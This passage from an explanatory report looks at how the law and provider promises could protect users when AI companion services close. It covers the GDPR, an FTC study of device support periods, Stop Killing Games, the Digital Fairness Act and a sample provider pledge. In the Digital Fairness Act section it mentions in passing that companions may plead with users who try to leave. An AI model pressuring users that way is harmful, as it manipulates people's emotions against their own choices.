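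Her own messages are mostly personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers them. Article 20 lets people receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a structured, machine-readable format and pass it to another company, or ask for a direct transfer where technically feasible. It applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators' guidance does not count conclusions a company draws about someone as data the person "provided", so a summary the model wrote about her may fall outside this right. She could still ask for a copy under Article 15, which gives a separate right of access. Data portability also must not harm other people's rights, which would matter for the ex-boyfriend's voice.

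Neither law sets a minimum time that a companion must last. The Directive doesn't define "reasonably in advance", and Article 19 is easier to apply to a service that changes than to one that ends. Under the GDPR, a company normally has a month to answer a request. With six days' notice, as on Qwen, a European user could ask for her data on the first day and still be waiting for it three weeks after her companion had gone.

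### The FTC's study of connected products

American buyers often can't find out how long a company will support a product. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), US Federal Trade Commission staff looked for this information on 184 connected products, from hearing aids to washing machines, spending up to three minutes on each product's web page and up to three more on a Google search.

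The researchers found no support period or end date on 163 of the pages, or 88.6%. Their search failed to find this information for 124 products, or 67.4%. Two pages promised "lifetime" support, but the manufacturer's own support pages gave an end date in 2028 for one product and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. For another product, Google's AI summary reported three to six months of software support, but that was the battery life.

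The staff didn't open linked manuals or terms, so some companies probably disclosed the period somewhere. The search found it elsewhere on the manufacturer's site for 30 products. But someone buying a robot for a child is unlikely to read the terms first, so the study is a fair test of what that buyer would learn.

The staff wrote that silence about support could be deceptive if the company had stated or implied that the product would keep working. Silence could also be unfair if it caused substantial harm that buyers couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. For products with a written warranty, it might also break the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act. The reasoning about deception could apply to a companion app too, although the study covered only devices.

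*FTC Report on Product Support for Smart Devices Suggests Future Enforcement Push*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, predicted that the Commission would act on the findings. The FTC staff study created no new duty, and the staff's views don't bind companies the way a regulation would.

### New rules in 2026

American states have so far mostly regulated how companions behave while they are running. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* describes that state's law as covering disclosure, safety, governance and reporting. No American bill seems to require notice before a companion service ends, though one may exist. China's rules require notice and a way to copy chats, but set no minimum period.

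The nearest parallel in Europe is Stop Killing Games, a campaign that wants video game publishers to warn players well before they shut a game's servers, and to let fans run their own servers or make the game work without any, according to Techdirt's *stop killing games*. More than a million people signed its petition. On 16 June 2026 the European Commission said it could not force publishers to keep games playable, because of copyright and other intellectual property rules, as Washenko (2026) reports in *The EU won't pursue a mandatory game preservation law*. The Commission offered instead to help draw up a voluntary code for a game's "end of life".

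A similar demand for companions would meet the same objection if it required companies to hand over their models. The objection would be weaker against a duty to give users notice and a readable copy of their own words, because this would take nothing from the company's intellectual property.

The campaigners then turned to the Digital Fairness Act, according to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026). The Commission published its proposal on 11 November. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would ban online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, and let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The ban could cover a companion's pleas when a user tries to leave. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so campaigners still have time to seek amendments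 on service closures.

### A statement a provider could publish

Companies don't need to wait for legislation. An invented provider, Lantern, could publish this:

> *What Lantern promises about your companion, from 1 January 2027.* We can't promise that your companion will last forever, but we promise the following to everyone who uses Lantern, free or paid. (1) The current model will stay available at the current price until at least 30 June 2027. (2) We will tell you in the app and by email at least 30 days before we withdraw a model or close Lantern. We will also give your companion the date, so that it can answer if you ask. (3) You can download your chats, saved memories and companion's description at any time, in one file that other software can read. (4) If we close, you can read and download everything for another 90 days, after which we will delete it. (5) We will refund any time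 you have paid for but can't use, within 14 days of closing. (6) If something puts people in serious danger, we may stop it immediately, despite points 1 and 2. We will tell you that day what we stopped and why, and points 3 to 5 will still apply. (7) We will not transfer your chats to a new owner unless you agree. (8) An independent trustee holds the money for points 2, 4 and 5 and publishes the balance every three months. (9) If we break any of these promises, we will pay you $50, in addition to anything else we owe you. We don't promise that a new model will sound the same, or that another app can bring your companion back.

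Most of these arrangements are easy to check. A user can try the download on the first day, and a journalist can count the days between a notice and a shutdown. Some of the periods have precedents. Dot gave 30 days' notice, and Doubao left chats readable for about 90 days.

If Lantern rented its model, it couldn't base point 1 on the supplier's general notice policy, because OpenAI gave developers using the last GPT-4o snapshots less time than its policy suggests. Lantern would need a contract with its supplier or a second model it controlled before it could honestly publish a date.

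Under point 6, Luka could still have removed explicit replies overnight in 2023, but it would have owed its users an explanation the same day. Moxie's families would have gained most from point 8, because by the time Embodied knew it needed a proper ending, it could not pay for one.

Bankruptcy could still defeat parts of the statement. A court might approve a sale on terms that conflict with point 7, and users owed $50 each might have to wait behind other creditors. Users could at least see from the trustee's balance that money was running short while they still had time to download their chats.
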